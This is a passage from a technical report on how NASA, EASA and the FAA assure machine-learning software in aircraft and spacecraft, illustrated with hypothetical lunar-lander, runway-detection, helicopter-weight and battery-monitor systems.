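- It detects and reports a potentially hazardous state and takes corrective action.

NASA's engineering and safety authorities jointly decide whether a project's network is harmless, so the project cannot make that decision alone. The decision must trace to the project's hazard analysis.

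The criteria cover more than software that steers a vehicle. NASA's *Determination of Safety-Critical Software* suggests questions for assurance staff, including whether the software processes or displays data that someone uses to make safety-critical decisions. A network that only reports a suspected engine fault to a flight controller could therefore be safety-critical, even though a person decides how to respond.

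### Requirements that are hard to apply to a network

SWE-134 lists twelve features that safety-critical and mission-critical software must have. For example, the software must start in a known safe state, reject out-of-sequence commands that would be hazardous, detect unintended changes to its memory, and check the integrity of its inputs and outputs. Conventional code around a neural network can supply most of these features. A checksum can reveal that radiation has altered a stored weight.

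Integrity checks can catch a dead camera or a garbled file, but not a network's wrong answer to a sharp, undamaged picture.

SWE-134 also prohibits any single software event or action from initiating an identified hazard. On a plain reading, a design does not comply if one wrong output from a network could cause a crash without another failure, however well the network scores in tests. Adding a second computer running the same network would not be enough, because redundant computers with the same software can fail in the same way, a possibility NASA tells analysts to consider in its guidance on SWE-205. This requirement probably shapes a learned flight system more than any other requirement does, because it concerns the design around the network and does not depend on anyone understanding the weights.

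Assurance staff must also confirm that the project has tested the values of any loaded data that affect hazardous behaviour. A network's weights are such data, but no weight has a correct value of its own, so the team can only test what all the weights do together.

SWE-219 requires 100% modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) of safety-critical components. NASA's *Code Coverage for Safety Critical Software* explains that the aim is to leave no safety-critical decision untested. However, a neural network can reach full MC/DC with almost no evidence that its outputs are right.

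NASA accepts in Topic 8.25 that traditional code coverage does not apply to neural networks. It tells projects to show instead that each component of the network affects the outputs. This test would find units that do nothing, but not wrong answers. For example, both units affect the output in the two-unit network used earlier to illustrate coverage, but the output is still wrong by 1000 when the input is 1.

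A related rule, SWE-220, caps the cyclomatic complexity of safety-critical components at 15. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, and a high value indicates that the code will be hard to test. A basic neural network program with three nested loops and one "if" has a complexity of 5 regardless of how many weights it uses, so a network can be hard to test and still score well below the limit.

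A project that cannot reach full coverage can ask for a waiver. NASA's guidance on SWE-219 offers a partial precedent in its discussion of VxWorks, a commercial operating system common in spacecraft. It says that full MC/DC coverage of such a product may not be achievable, and that projects can rely on the vendor's certification, earlier testing and history of use, and thoroughly test the most important functions. A new neural network has no comparable history, and the history of an older one covers only the inputs it has already processed. The same guidance warns that reusing software in a new setting without validating it again has contributed to accidents.

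### Independent verification and validation

SWE-141 requires some projects to have independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which an outside organisation checks both the software and its requirements. This organisation must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. NASA has an IV&V Facility for this work, and the project does not control its funding. The project must give the reviewers its source code, data and development records, and must track every issue they raise until it is closed.

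The requirement covers all NASA Category 1 projects and Category 2 projects with payloads in NASA's two strictest risk classes. The directive also lets the head of a mission directorate select other projects, although NASA's May 2026 article attributes this power to the agency's safety chief. The safety chief makes the final decision on any request for relief from SWE-141.

Using a neural network does not trigger independent verification and validation (IV&V). NASA often first tries learned components on small, cheap missions, which may get no independent review unless someone selects them for it.

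Independent review has been valuable for conventional software. The group at Ames found Remote Agent's deadlock in a weekend using only the source code. Reviewers of a neural network would learn little from its code and would need the training images, rejected versions and test results. Topic 8.25 helps by treating these as part of the software product. It applies existing rules on access to source code and code-generator inputs, and tells projects to archive their datasets, weights and modelling assumptions.

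### Relief from a requirement, and who accepts the risk

Tailoring is NASA's term for modifying a requirement or obtaining relief from it. The project gives its reasons, assesses the risk and enters the request in a table called the requirements mapping matrix. The technical authorities, who are engineering and safety officials independent of the project's management, then approve or reject it. Some requests go to headquarters. The responsible manager must formally accept the risk that remains. If the risk is to human safety, the people who would bear it, such as the astronauts on a crewed lander, must formally agree to it, either themselves or through an official spokesperson. Their supervisors must also agree.

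Tailoring allows projects to fly a learned component without a special rule for AI, and it leaves a record of who accepted each unmet requirement and why. But the directive has no scale for judging how much other evidence would make up for a missing kind of evidence. A technical authority asked to waive a coverage requirement for a neural network has to decide what is enough, and two authorities could reasonably disagree.

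### The advice in Topic 8.25

Topic 8.25 applies to everything from small neural networks to language models that act on their own. Much of it concerns office and ground systems, with advice on prompts, document retrieval and changes in suppliers' prices. The advice most relevant to flight begins with a recommendation to use AI only in roles that are not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case and risk controls.

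The safety case should set out the hazards, the measures against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. NASA wants projects to review it at key decision points, when the agency formally decides whether a project may continue. The handbook lists these contents but gives no criteria for judging whether the argument is good enough. Such cases may still become more common at NASA, since Dezfuli and colleagues proposed a draft case-based standard for safety and mission success in 2024.

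NASA also advises projects to set probabilistic acceptance thresholds before deployment. Unlike conventional pass-or-fail requirements, these allow a stated proportion of errors. For example, a team might require a network to find at least 99% of craters wider than two metres. The choice of test images matters as much as the percentage, because a network could miss every crater in deep shadow and still pass if those craters made up less than 1% of the test. Topic 8.25 gives no figures for these thresholds and does not tie them to the severity of a failure, whereas civil regulators set their target failure rates according to severity.

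After deployment, projects should watch for two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, for example because dust has built up on a lens. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, as when a worn pump starts to vibrate in a way that used to indicate a fault but is now normal. NASA recommends setting limits in advance, along with criteria for retraining. This suits an instrument that works for years, but a lander uses its network for a few minutes, so its team would have to look for drift in pictures taken during the cruise or from orbit, while there was still time to send a correction.

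*Using Software Assurance in AI Systems*, a February 2026 article from NASA's safety office, justifies continuous testing by saying that AI systems keep learning after deployment. A frozen model does not, but monitoring it is still useful because its surroundings can change.

To guard against immediate danger, Topic 8.25 recommends run-time monitoring and "circuit breakers", which stop the AI when a safety measure crosses a limit. Possible signals include the network's reported confidence and how often it declines to answer. These signals come from the network itself, which can report high confidence in a wrong answer, so a breaker that relied on them alone would miss some of the worst errors. Stopping the network also helps only if the craft can continue without it.

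NASA lists six documents as the minimum set for a project that uses AI:

- an assessment of whether AI suits the task
- an evaluation plan with benchmarks
- reports on the origin and quality of the data
- the safety case
- a security threat model, with the results of simulated attacks
- a description of how the components connect, with a plan for replacing the model

The suitability assessment could be the hardest for a flight project to write. NASA advises using machine learning only when engineers cannot write explicit rules or the problem is inherently statistical. For example, a team proposing a neural network to guide a landing would have to explain what Perseverance's hand-written map-matching software could not do.

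### Conflicting statements on safety-critical AI

Topic 8.25 warns software managers that there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles, and says that projects must keep human oversight and independent verification. The same page allows projects to use AI as safety-critical code if they prepare and vet a plan for developing, training and testing it. They must also explain why they are using AI in such a role and whether it will act "with or without any other checks".

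The two statements are compatible if "certify" means "prove". NASA's position would then be that nobody can prove a learned component safe, but an authority may accept one based on a good argument, as the recommended limit also implies. NASA probably intends this reading, since it accepts other software without proof.

It does not settle whether a human must oversee the AI. The warning requires human oversight, while the permission allows an AI to act with no other check. Nobody on Earth can intervene in a Mars landing, so the warning, read strictly, would rule out learned software for an uncrewed landing there, while the permission would not. Because neither statement is binding, each project's technical authorities must decide.

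Safety Critical Labs' *AI Requirements Framework* (2026), by an author affiliated with NASA, says existing software standards do not address some AI failures and proposes nine areas of requirements to cover them. These areas include test coverage for machine learning and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. The framework is not NASA policy. If it is right about the gaps, a network could meet every current requirement and still lack key evidence about these failures.

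### A crater detector for a lunar lander

Suppose a NASA centre is building an uncrewed Moon lander. A frozen neural network marks the craters in each descent image. Conventional software then matches the craters to a map, calculates the lander's position and steers it toward a safe site.

The lander's software is Class B because it flies in space without people. If NASA later adapted the lander for a crew, the software would move to Class A, and SWE-021 would require the project manager to update the plans and begin changing any affected supplier contracts.

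It is less clear whether the network is safety-critical. It processes data that other software uses for a critical action, and a position error could bring the lander down on a boulder, but no people would be near the crash. NASA's standard defines "safety-critical" to include major damage and mission failure, which would cover the crash. The handbook's guidance on SWE-205 describes safety-critical software more narrowly, in terms of hazards to people and damage to facilities.

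If the authorities decide that the network is only mission-critical, SWE-134 still applies, but the coverage and complexity rules do not. NASA's recommended limit on AI would not apply either, because it concerns only safety-critical uses. The rest of this example uses the standard's broader definition, since the standard is binding and the handbook is not, and therefore treats the network as safety-critical.

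| Evidence for the crater detector | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the software class and safety-critical decision | SWE-020, SWE-205, SWE-176 | Binding |
| Safe states, integrity checks and protection against a single wrong output | SWE-134 | Binding |
| Full MC/DC coverage, or a signed waiver | SWE-219 | Binding |
| Independent review of the software and data | SWE-141, SWE-178 | Binding if the project is in a listed category or selected |
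| Reasons for using a network instead of written rules | Topic 8.25 | Guidance |
| Origin and quality of the training images | Topic 8.25 | Guidance |
| Detection thresholds set before deployment | Topic 8.25 | Guidance |
| AI safety case | Topic 8.25 | Guidance |

To meet SWE-134, the team could compare the position calculated from the craters with an estimate from the lander's motion sensors, and reject the crater position if the two differ by too much. The team must also define a safe state, which NASA's standard describes as one in which hazards are inhibited and all hazardous actuators are in a non-hazardous condition. Switching off the engine would achieve that on the ground but would destroy the lander during descent. The nearest equivalent during descent might be to climb back to orbit while there is enough fuel, and after that to continue landing with the motion sensors alone.

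The coverage tests would pass easily and show little, so the team would rely on images. Most would probably come from a simulator, because few real descents have produced pictures of the chosen site. NASA warns in Topic 8.25 that training on simulated data compounds errors, since the network approximates a simulation that is itself an approximation. If the simulator draws shadows too softly, the network may learn to find craters by shadow edges that look different on the Moon. NASA also wants validation to use data beyond the training and test sets, and photographs from orbit or earlier landings could serve.

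The engineering and safety authorities would sign the requirements mapping matrix, including any waivers. The project manager would accept the remaining risk and, if IV&V applied, resolve the reviewers' issues. The "appropriate authority" would approve the safety case, but Topic 8.25 does not identify that authority. The project would be wise to agree early on who it is, because the safety case is the only document that brings together the simulated images, the comparison with the motion sensors and the fallback. Everything in the table that is specific to learned software is guidance, so a project under pressure could omit it and still comply with the directive.

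### The AI inventory and federal rules

NASA also answers to rules for AI across the US government, which deal with governance more than engineering. The agency's inspector general examined its AI governance framework, standards and cybersecurity controls in a 2023 audit, *NASA's Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. Federal law also requires agencies to publish an inventory of their uses of AI. (NASA is now changing "AI" to "super intelligence" in its public communications, as Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024) notes in its updated description, because of an executive order of 29 September 2026.)

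NASA reported 18 uses of AI for 2024 and 425 for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren attributed the rise to a reporting change that added research and development, not to any major change in actual use. NASA has since submitted its 2026 inventory, and its *AI Inventory* notes that many of the entries were still in formulation or development.

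The count is a poor guide to how much learned software NASA flies, because the agency defines AI broadly. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide for research on human subjects, gives the definition, which comes from a 2019 defence law. It covers systems that learn from data, but also any artificial system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight. Perseverance's hand-written driving software would fit the second description.

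Federal rules are stricter for "high-impact" AI. Agencies had to make such uses meet minimum risk-management practices by a 2026 deadline or end them. NASA initially identified three uses as potentially high-impact, but after assessing them decided that they did not meet the criteria. At the time of FedScoop's report, it had one high-impact use. Dooren said that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of NASA's AI in research.

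A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for an agency's decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventories, called that definition extremely narrow. The crater detector would be hard to classify under this definition, because conventional software makes the final choice of landing site and uses the motion sensors as well as the detector's output. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. The crater detector would be classified as high-impact under that test.

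## The European approach: controlling the data and the training

NASA's handbook advises projects to record where their training images came from, but no NASA rule specific to AI requires it. EASA's approach centres on such records. In 2021 it argued that assurance should shift to the data and the learning (quoted in Aviation Today, *EASA awaits industry feedback*, 2021). It called this learning assurance, meaning the evidence that data, training and testing have produced a model that performs as intended in its operational design domain (ODD).

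The argument resembles the one behind DO-178C, which controls requirements and code because they determine how ordinary software behaves. A neural network gets its behaviour from examples and a training procedure, so developers should specify, control and check these. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that "the behaviour of the model cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

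The best reason to examine the process is that some mistakes can be found in records of the images and labels but not in the finished network or its test scores. For example, if a labelling tool places every runway corner three pixels too far to the left, the network learns the offset, and a test set labelled with the same tool won't expose the error. If the test images come from the same landings as the training images, the network may score 99% and still fail at a new airport.

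Aviation already relies on evidence about process when it grades software by how strictly its developers worked.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a V. The left side goes down from the system's requirements to the code, and the right side goes back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA wrote a joint report with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based aids for pilots, and called it its first major step in defining learning assurance. The report adds another V for learning, which turns the diagram into a W. In the first half, developers turn requirements into data and a trained model, and check the model on ground computers. In the second half, they move the model to the aircraft's computer and check it again.

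The runway network described earlier, which finds four keypoints in a camera image, can illustrate what each step produces. A simpler network, which estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff, provides real examples of the requirements. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes this work by Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA. Helicopters have no onboard sensor for their weight, so operators add up cautious estimates for fuel, crew, passengers and cargo. The network estimates the weight from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals.

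### Requirements and operating conditions

The process starts with the usual safety assessment, which sets the network's design assurance level. Valot and colleagues assumed level C. Developers then write requirements for the "machine learning constituent", the model plus the software that prepares its inputs and converts its outputs.

No known formula connects the helicopter's weight to the measurements, so nobody can write an ordinary requirement that states what output a given input should produce. Valot and colleagues set two statistical limits instead: the mean error had to be below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, and the estimates had to account for more than 80% of the variation in the true weights.

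A limit on the average error can allow large individual errors. The runway network's tolerance is around two pixels, so a team might require a mean error below that. A network with an error of one pixel in each of 99 images and 80 pixels in the hundredth would pass, with a mean error of 1.79 pixels. The team would also need to limit how often the error may exceed two pixels, and by how much.

Developers also define the ODD at this stage. The helicopter's ODD is a permitted range for each of the 14 measurements, narrowed where the data are sparse or the model performs badly. Simple onboard rules can mark the estimate invalid when a measurement falls outside the ODD.

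The runway network's ODD is harder to monitor. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a dataset for runway detection, defines part of its ODD as a cone of positions along the approach. An aircraft could use satellite navigation to check that it is inside the cone. But range checks on the image would achieve little, because even in a picture of fog, every pixel has a permitted brightness.

More careful specification can help. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) applied a structured version of EASA's process to a collision-avoidance system and produced a more detailed ODD than earlier work had for the same use. That system works with quantities such as distance and speed, which are much easier to set limits on than the appearance of a runway.

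By the end of this step, the runway team should have a requirements document and a description of the ODD. Reviewers compare these with the needs of the whole landing system.

### Collecting and dividing the images

The team uses the ODD to plan the dataset. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) examines this task for camera-based landing. The team might divide distance from the runway into six bands, sideways angle into five, descent angle into four, sun position into four, visibility into three and runway surface into three, which gives 4,320 combinations. At 100 images each, the team would need 432,000 images, and adding one more condition with three values would triple that number.

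Simulated images make such numbers affordable. *LARD* (2023), the predecessor of *LARD 2.0*, includes a program that generates runway images from Google Earth and labels them automatically, so researchers can add new runways without paying people to mark the corners. But generated images look like their source, so if the source contains little haze, adding more runways will not train the network to handle haze.

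EASA wants the data to be complete, covering all the relevant conditions, and representative, reflecting how often those conditions occur in service. These aims can conflict. If haze is rare, a representative test set contains so few hazy images that failures on them barely change the overall score. The team can collect extra hazy images and report the results on them separately.

The team then divides the images into three sets. It trains the network on the training set, uses the validation set to choose between versions, and keeps the test set for the final check. It should assign whole airports to each set, not individual images, because two frames taken a second apart on the same approach are almost identical. It should also avoid using the test set to improve the network. If the team adjusts the network after each test until the score is good enough, the test set has in effect become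 part of the training.

This step produces the three datasets, along with records of where each image came from, how the team labelled it and which set it belongs to.

### Training and testing the model

Before training, the team writes down the network's structure, the measure of error that training will reduce, the software versions and the rule for stopping. It should also record the random starting values so that another engineer can repeat the run. Training several times from different starting values is a useful check, because if the resulting networks perform very differently, a good score from one of them may be luck.

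Training produces a frozen model and a description complete enough for someone else to build it. Valot and colleagues exported their model to a standard-format file containing every calculation and weight.

The team then tests the model on images it has not used before. The main issue is generalisation, which is whether the model performs as required on data from outside the development sets. Valot and colleagues required at least a 99% probability that the mean error over the whole ODD is within 5% of the value measured on the test set. If the measured error were 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, the upper limit would be 3.15%.

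This requirement determines the minimum size of the test set. If the individual errors vary by about as much as their average size, the usual formula gives (2.576 / 0.05)², or about 2,650 samples, where 2.576 comes from the 99% probability and 0.05 is the permitted 5% difference.

A few thousand samples are easy to obtain, but the formula assumes that they are independent and come from the same conditions as real flights. Frames from one approach are not independent, and simulated images may not resemble real ones. The result also concerns only the average error, and showing that very large errors are extremely rare would take far more data.

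The runway team must also test robustness, using images with glare, dirt on the lens or worn runway markings. The helicopter's much narrower robustness requirement is that numbers inside the network stay within their permitted ranges. A separate stability requirement limits the effect of rounding errors. Developers can check both fairly precisely, but neither check shows how a camera-based network would respond to an unusual shadow.

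This step produces a test report, which should list results by condition and record every requirement the model did not meet. Methods for some of these tests are still in development, and EASA has supported research on them through the MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) project.

### Moving the model to the aircraft

The second half of the W is closer to ordinary software engineering, but moving the model to an avionics computer can still change it. These computers are slower than the machines used for training and handle numbers differently. Valot and colleagues found that the standard design for their kind of network needed slow exponential calculations and let some internal values grow without limit. They replaced the functions responsible with simpler ones that cut values off at fixed limits.

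The team stored the weights separately from the code so that engineers could retrain the model without altering the program. The new weights would still change the helicopter's behaviour, so the team would have to repeat the model's tests.

To check the transfer, Valot and colleagues required the onboard version to match the trained model's outputs bit for bit and to finish each calculation in under a millisecond. They tested it on two computers with different processors and compilers, and concluded that it was suitable for onboard functions such as alerting.

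A runway network might not meet such a strict requirement. Image networks are large, and engineers often store their weights with fewer digits to make them run faster, which slightly changes the outputs. In that case, the team would have to set a tolerance in advance and repeat the accuracy tests on the aircraft's computer. It would then test the network with the real camera and the software that calculates the aircraft's position, and finally in flight.

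The link between the two halves of the W is still unsettled. Valot and colleagues found it unclear how the requirements for a learned model should connect to the high-level requirements in DO-178C. They proposed treating the two sets of requirements as the same, which let them use established software methods from that point on.

### Independent verification of the data

In EASA's process, people who did not do the original work also check the data and learning. For the runway network, these reviewers could relabel a sample of images by hand, which would expose the three-pixel offset. They could also look for airports that appear in both the training and test sets. They should compare the data with the final ODD, which the landing system's designers may have changed since the team collected the images. If the designers had lowered the minimum visibility from five kilometres to three, the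 network would need new images and new tests, however good its existing results were.

The reviewers' report completes the evidence the runway team would show a regulator. Their review is like the independent review that NASA requires for some projects, but it focuses on the data.

### The draft industry standard

Manufacturers usually follow industry standards to show regulators that they meet the rules. The SAE and EUROCAE committee that published the 2021 statement of concerns is writing a standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers the machine learning constituent and leaves the rest of the system to existing standards.

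The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The model must not change while in service, and its assurance level can be no higher than C, so a developer cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. The committee presents this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

These limits could affect safeguards as well as main functions. The helicopter system has a second learned model, meant to warn that the weight estimate may be unreliable by detecting measurements unlike those in the training data. It was trained without labels, so the first edition would not cover it, and a developer would need some other way to justify it.

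The standard's publication date has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE listed a target of 31 December 2025. By August the committee had about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot to address and was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. Reports on example uses and on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so developers may have to apply the standard for months before the examples are available.

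### From guidance to rules

EASA began with guidance. Its *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* appeared in December 2021 and covered systems that assist a person. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, also called Concept Paper Issue 02, followed in March 2024 and added systems that work in a team with people. EASA warns that following Issue 02 does not guarantee approval. Although neither document is binding, EASA can apply the guidance to a particular aircraft through a Certification Review Item, a project document that deals with a specific certification issue.

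Formal rulemaking started on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says the proposal covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, so its scope is wider than that of the first edition of ED-324. EASA first allowed three months for comments, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but later gave the closing date as 10 March 2026.

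EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA still had to respond to comments on the first proposal. By 2 December, EASA had not listed a consultation on the second. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* names 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects from aircraft design to ground handling.

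EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. EASA still listed the draft as "proposed" on 5 December.

The European Union's AI Act also affects aviation through this rulemaking. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take these requirements into account, but most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to such components in certified aircraft. The data governance requirement fits well with learning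 assurance, since both require developers to justify how they chose and prepared their data.

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus may give EASA more time. Mandarà and Gogni (2026), in *Digital Omnibus On AI*, report that the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until standards and guidance were ready, while the European Parliament accepted a delay but did not want it to depend on a Commission decision. Such a delay would probably have little practical effect on an avionics company, because the company's duties will come from aviation rules that EASA has not finished. Many of the other proposed changes, such as those to staff training in AI and public registration, concern requirements that Article 108 does not bring into aviation.

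### Certification projects

Regulators can approve a learned system before general rules exist by writing a special condition, which sets extra requirements for a feature that the current rules do not cover adequately. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* takes this approach. It finds the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning and uses EASA's framework to supply the missing requirements.

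Daedalean's first joint project with EASA used a neural network to guide landings from camera images. Their second, reported in *CoDANN II*, examined a network that detects other aircraft. The report considers how to recognise unfamiliar inputs and how to combine the network with conventional tracking software, which follows an object from one image to the next. Tracking can reject a false detection that appears in only one frame, but not an error that persists through many frames.

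The first approvals were likely to be for systems that alert pilots. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that AI might appear within 12 months in runway overrun awareness and alerting systems, and then in traffic detection. An overrun system warns the crew when the aircraft may be unable to stop before the end of the runway.

As of early December 2026, neither project appears to have led to a publicly announced certification of an airborne learned function. Test flights, joint reports and special conditions are signs of progress, but not approvals.

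Alerting is a sensible place to start because the crew can still look outside and decide what to do. If the system misses a warning, they are about as well off as they would be without it, unless they have come to rely on it. Some companies are avoiding learned components altogether. EASA noted in Issue 02 that aviation's high safety standards were leading some applicants to return to AI based on explicit knowledge.

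### Whether a good process produces a good model

The main objection to learning assurance is that a team can follow every step and still produce a bad model. Nobody can trace the weights back to the requirements, and careful records of the images do not show whether the network relies on shadows or colours that nobody intended it to use. DO-178C's reasoning also has gaps, but they are easier to accept after decades of service, which learning assurance does not have.

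EASA replies that its process tests the model as well as controlling how developers make it. A network that relied on shadows should do badly on test images with different shadows, provided the team thought to include such images. EASA also asks for stronger evidence where the risk is greater. In 2021 it promised to open the black box only "as much as practicable", and its framework has a separate part for reducing the risk that remains when developers cannot fully explain a model.

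This is a good answer to the criticism that learning assurance is only paperwork, but it is also an admission that the process cannot guarantee a good model. The level C limit in ED-324 suggests the same. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites an argument by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that the rest of a system should compensate for a component with weak assurance, for example by checking its output while it runs.

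The runway network would need this kind of help if it guided automatic landings. An undetected error just above the ground could be catastrophic, which calls for level A, but the draft standard goes no higher than level C. The network's developers could limit it to advising a pilot who can see the runway, or they could add a system that detects and rejects wrong positions without relying on the network.

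## The American approach: arguing from properties of the finished system

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft ED-324 standard's emphasis on how developers train a model, and wants more attention paid to the finished model. EASA also tests the finished model, and the FAA also examines training data, so the two agencies differ in emphasis. The FAA's approach still changes what a company has to show, and leaves more of the reasoning to the company.

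### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's 2024 roadmap applies existing aviation rules to AI except where they prove inadequate. The rules for aircraft equipment mostly specify a required result and let the manufacturer choose the method. The manufacturer must show that the equipment performs its intended function and does not introduce an unacceptable hazard. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for a frozen model, but it has no generally accepted way to show that a neural network meets them.

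The FAA also insists on treating AI as a tool. It accepts that AI can do an autopilot's job but refuses to call it a copilot, because human terms obscure who is responsible. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task moves to the system's designer. A pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may also wrongly expect it to fail the way a person would.

Nobody yet knows what evidence will be enough, so the FAA plans to learn from individual projects. It wants companies to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects, and has put aside AI that keeps learning in service for now. EASA, by contrast, began with general guidance. In 2024 the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

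The roadmap scheduled drafts of two documents for the end of 2024: a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and a memo listing points to discuss with the FAA. Position papers on particular uses of AI were due in early 2026. It is unclear whether any of these has appeared. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026), a study by GE for the FAA, still cited the first version of the roadmap for the agency's position, so an updated roadmap had probably not appeared when the study was written.

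### How the FAA approves a new kind of system

Until general guidance exists, the FAA settles questions about AI for each project separately, using issue papers that record the certification problem, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the solution they agree on. The FAA can add special conditions for novel features. The applicant also needs an accepted means of compliance, which is a method of showing that the design meets a rule. For software, the usual means is DO-178C.

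Collins Aerospace has taken a neural network through part of this process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose this function because the pilot can ignore the advice, which puts the function at level D. The company gave the FAA a paper describing the network, its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The agreement covers how Collins may show compliance and is not an approval of the equipment.

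The FAA has since told industry which characteristics of a trained model it wants applicants to set requirements for:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error when the model makes predictions
- confidence, a statistical measure of how good an output is
- sensitivity, or how much a change in the input alters the output
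- completeness of the data across the valid inputs

Applicants must then show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The list specifies what to measure, but applicants also need an argument for why good results would mean the aircraft is safe.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The FAA and NASA have both considered basing such arguments on three Overarching Properties. A working group of specialists from government and industry developed them, and NASA published the definitions in 2019:

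- Intent: the written record of what the system should do is correct and complete, compared with what its stakeholders need. Those needs include the demands of regulations and of the safety assessment.
- Correctness: the system as built does what the record specifies, under all foreseeable operating conditions, normal and abnormal.
- Innocuity: if any part of the system goes beyond what the record requires, that part has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that would compromise the safety assessment.

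The Boeing 737 MAX software did what its requirements specified, so its fault was a failure of Intent. Forgotten code that switches off a display would violate Innocuity, even if every required function worked.

The best reason to use these properties is that an applicant must explain what each piece of evidence is for. DO-178C doesn't spell out its argument, so it offers little help when an activity such as measuring code coverage stops being informative. An applicant using the properties can explain that the activity is no longer informative and offer other evidence for the same claim.

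Daw and Holloway argue in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that checklists suit mature technologies because experts already agree on what a developer should show. For a new technology, the applicant has to justify the objectives as well as the work done to meet them. The properties can also apply to very different products. Daw and Holloway list case studies of a drone's geofencing system, an auxiliary power unit, code generators and a collision-avoidance network.

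An applicant who uses the properties still needs the rest of the safety process and must already have a safety assessment, a record of the operating conditions and an assurance level for the system. The definitions also assume that stakeholders know enough to express their needs.

### An argument for a battery monitor

GE's researchers first tried the properties on a low-risk system. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023), Paul, Prince and colleagues designed a monitor for the battery that keeps a flight recorder running for ten minutes after the aircraft loses power. One neural network estimates how much charge is left, and the monitor triggers a recharge at 30% or below. Another estimates how much of its original capacity the battery retains, and the monitor flags the battery for maintenance at 70% or below. The system is at level D because a failure would have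 minor effects.

For each property, the team wrote a claim that the network software has it, a justification and a set of premises. If the reasoning is sound and all the premises are true, the claim follows. Each premise needs its own evidence:

| Property | Premise | Evidence proposed at level D |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements cover all the relevant needs | Review of the requirements |
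| Intent | Someone can verify the requirements | Review of the test plan |
| Intent | The development data contain no malicious samples | None required |
| Intent | The design deals with abnormal inputs | Review of the design |
| Correctness | The developers used the intended data | None required |
| Correctness | The final test data represent the operating conditions | Review of the data |
| Correctness | The software meets its requirements | Test results |
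| Correctness | The software handles abnormal inputs | Robustness tests |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every harmful failure mode | Review of the assessment |
| Innocuity | The requirements mitigate all those failure modes | Review of the requirements |

The team left out two premises because DO-178C does not require the equivalent checks at level D. At a higher level, the team would need evidence for all ten premises.

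The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. It is hard to show directly for a neural network because reviewers cannot trace the network's weights to requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore argued indirectly that if the team has identified every harmful failure mode, the requirements mitigate all of them, and the software meets its requirements, then no part of the software can have an unacceptable impact.

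The data came from laboratory tests of only four batteries. The team used three to develop the capacity network and one to develop the charge network. Daw and Holloway report that the project established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about how representative the data were. That result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument, which relies on Correctness to establish Innocuity.

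### A runway-alignment system at level A

For a harder test, the GE team chose from four candidates a hypothetical system that would keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. It might serve as a backup if the pilots lost consciousness. The team considered versions with and without a person able to override it, and assumed level A for both because a failure in either could be catastrophic.

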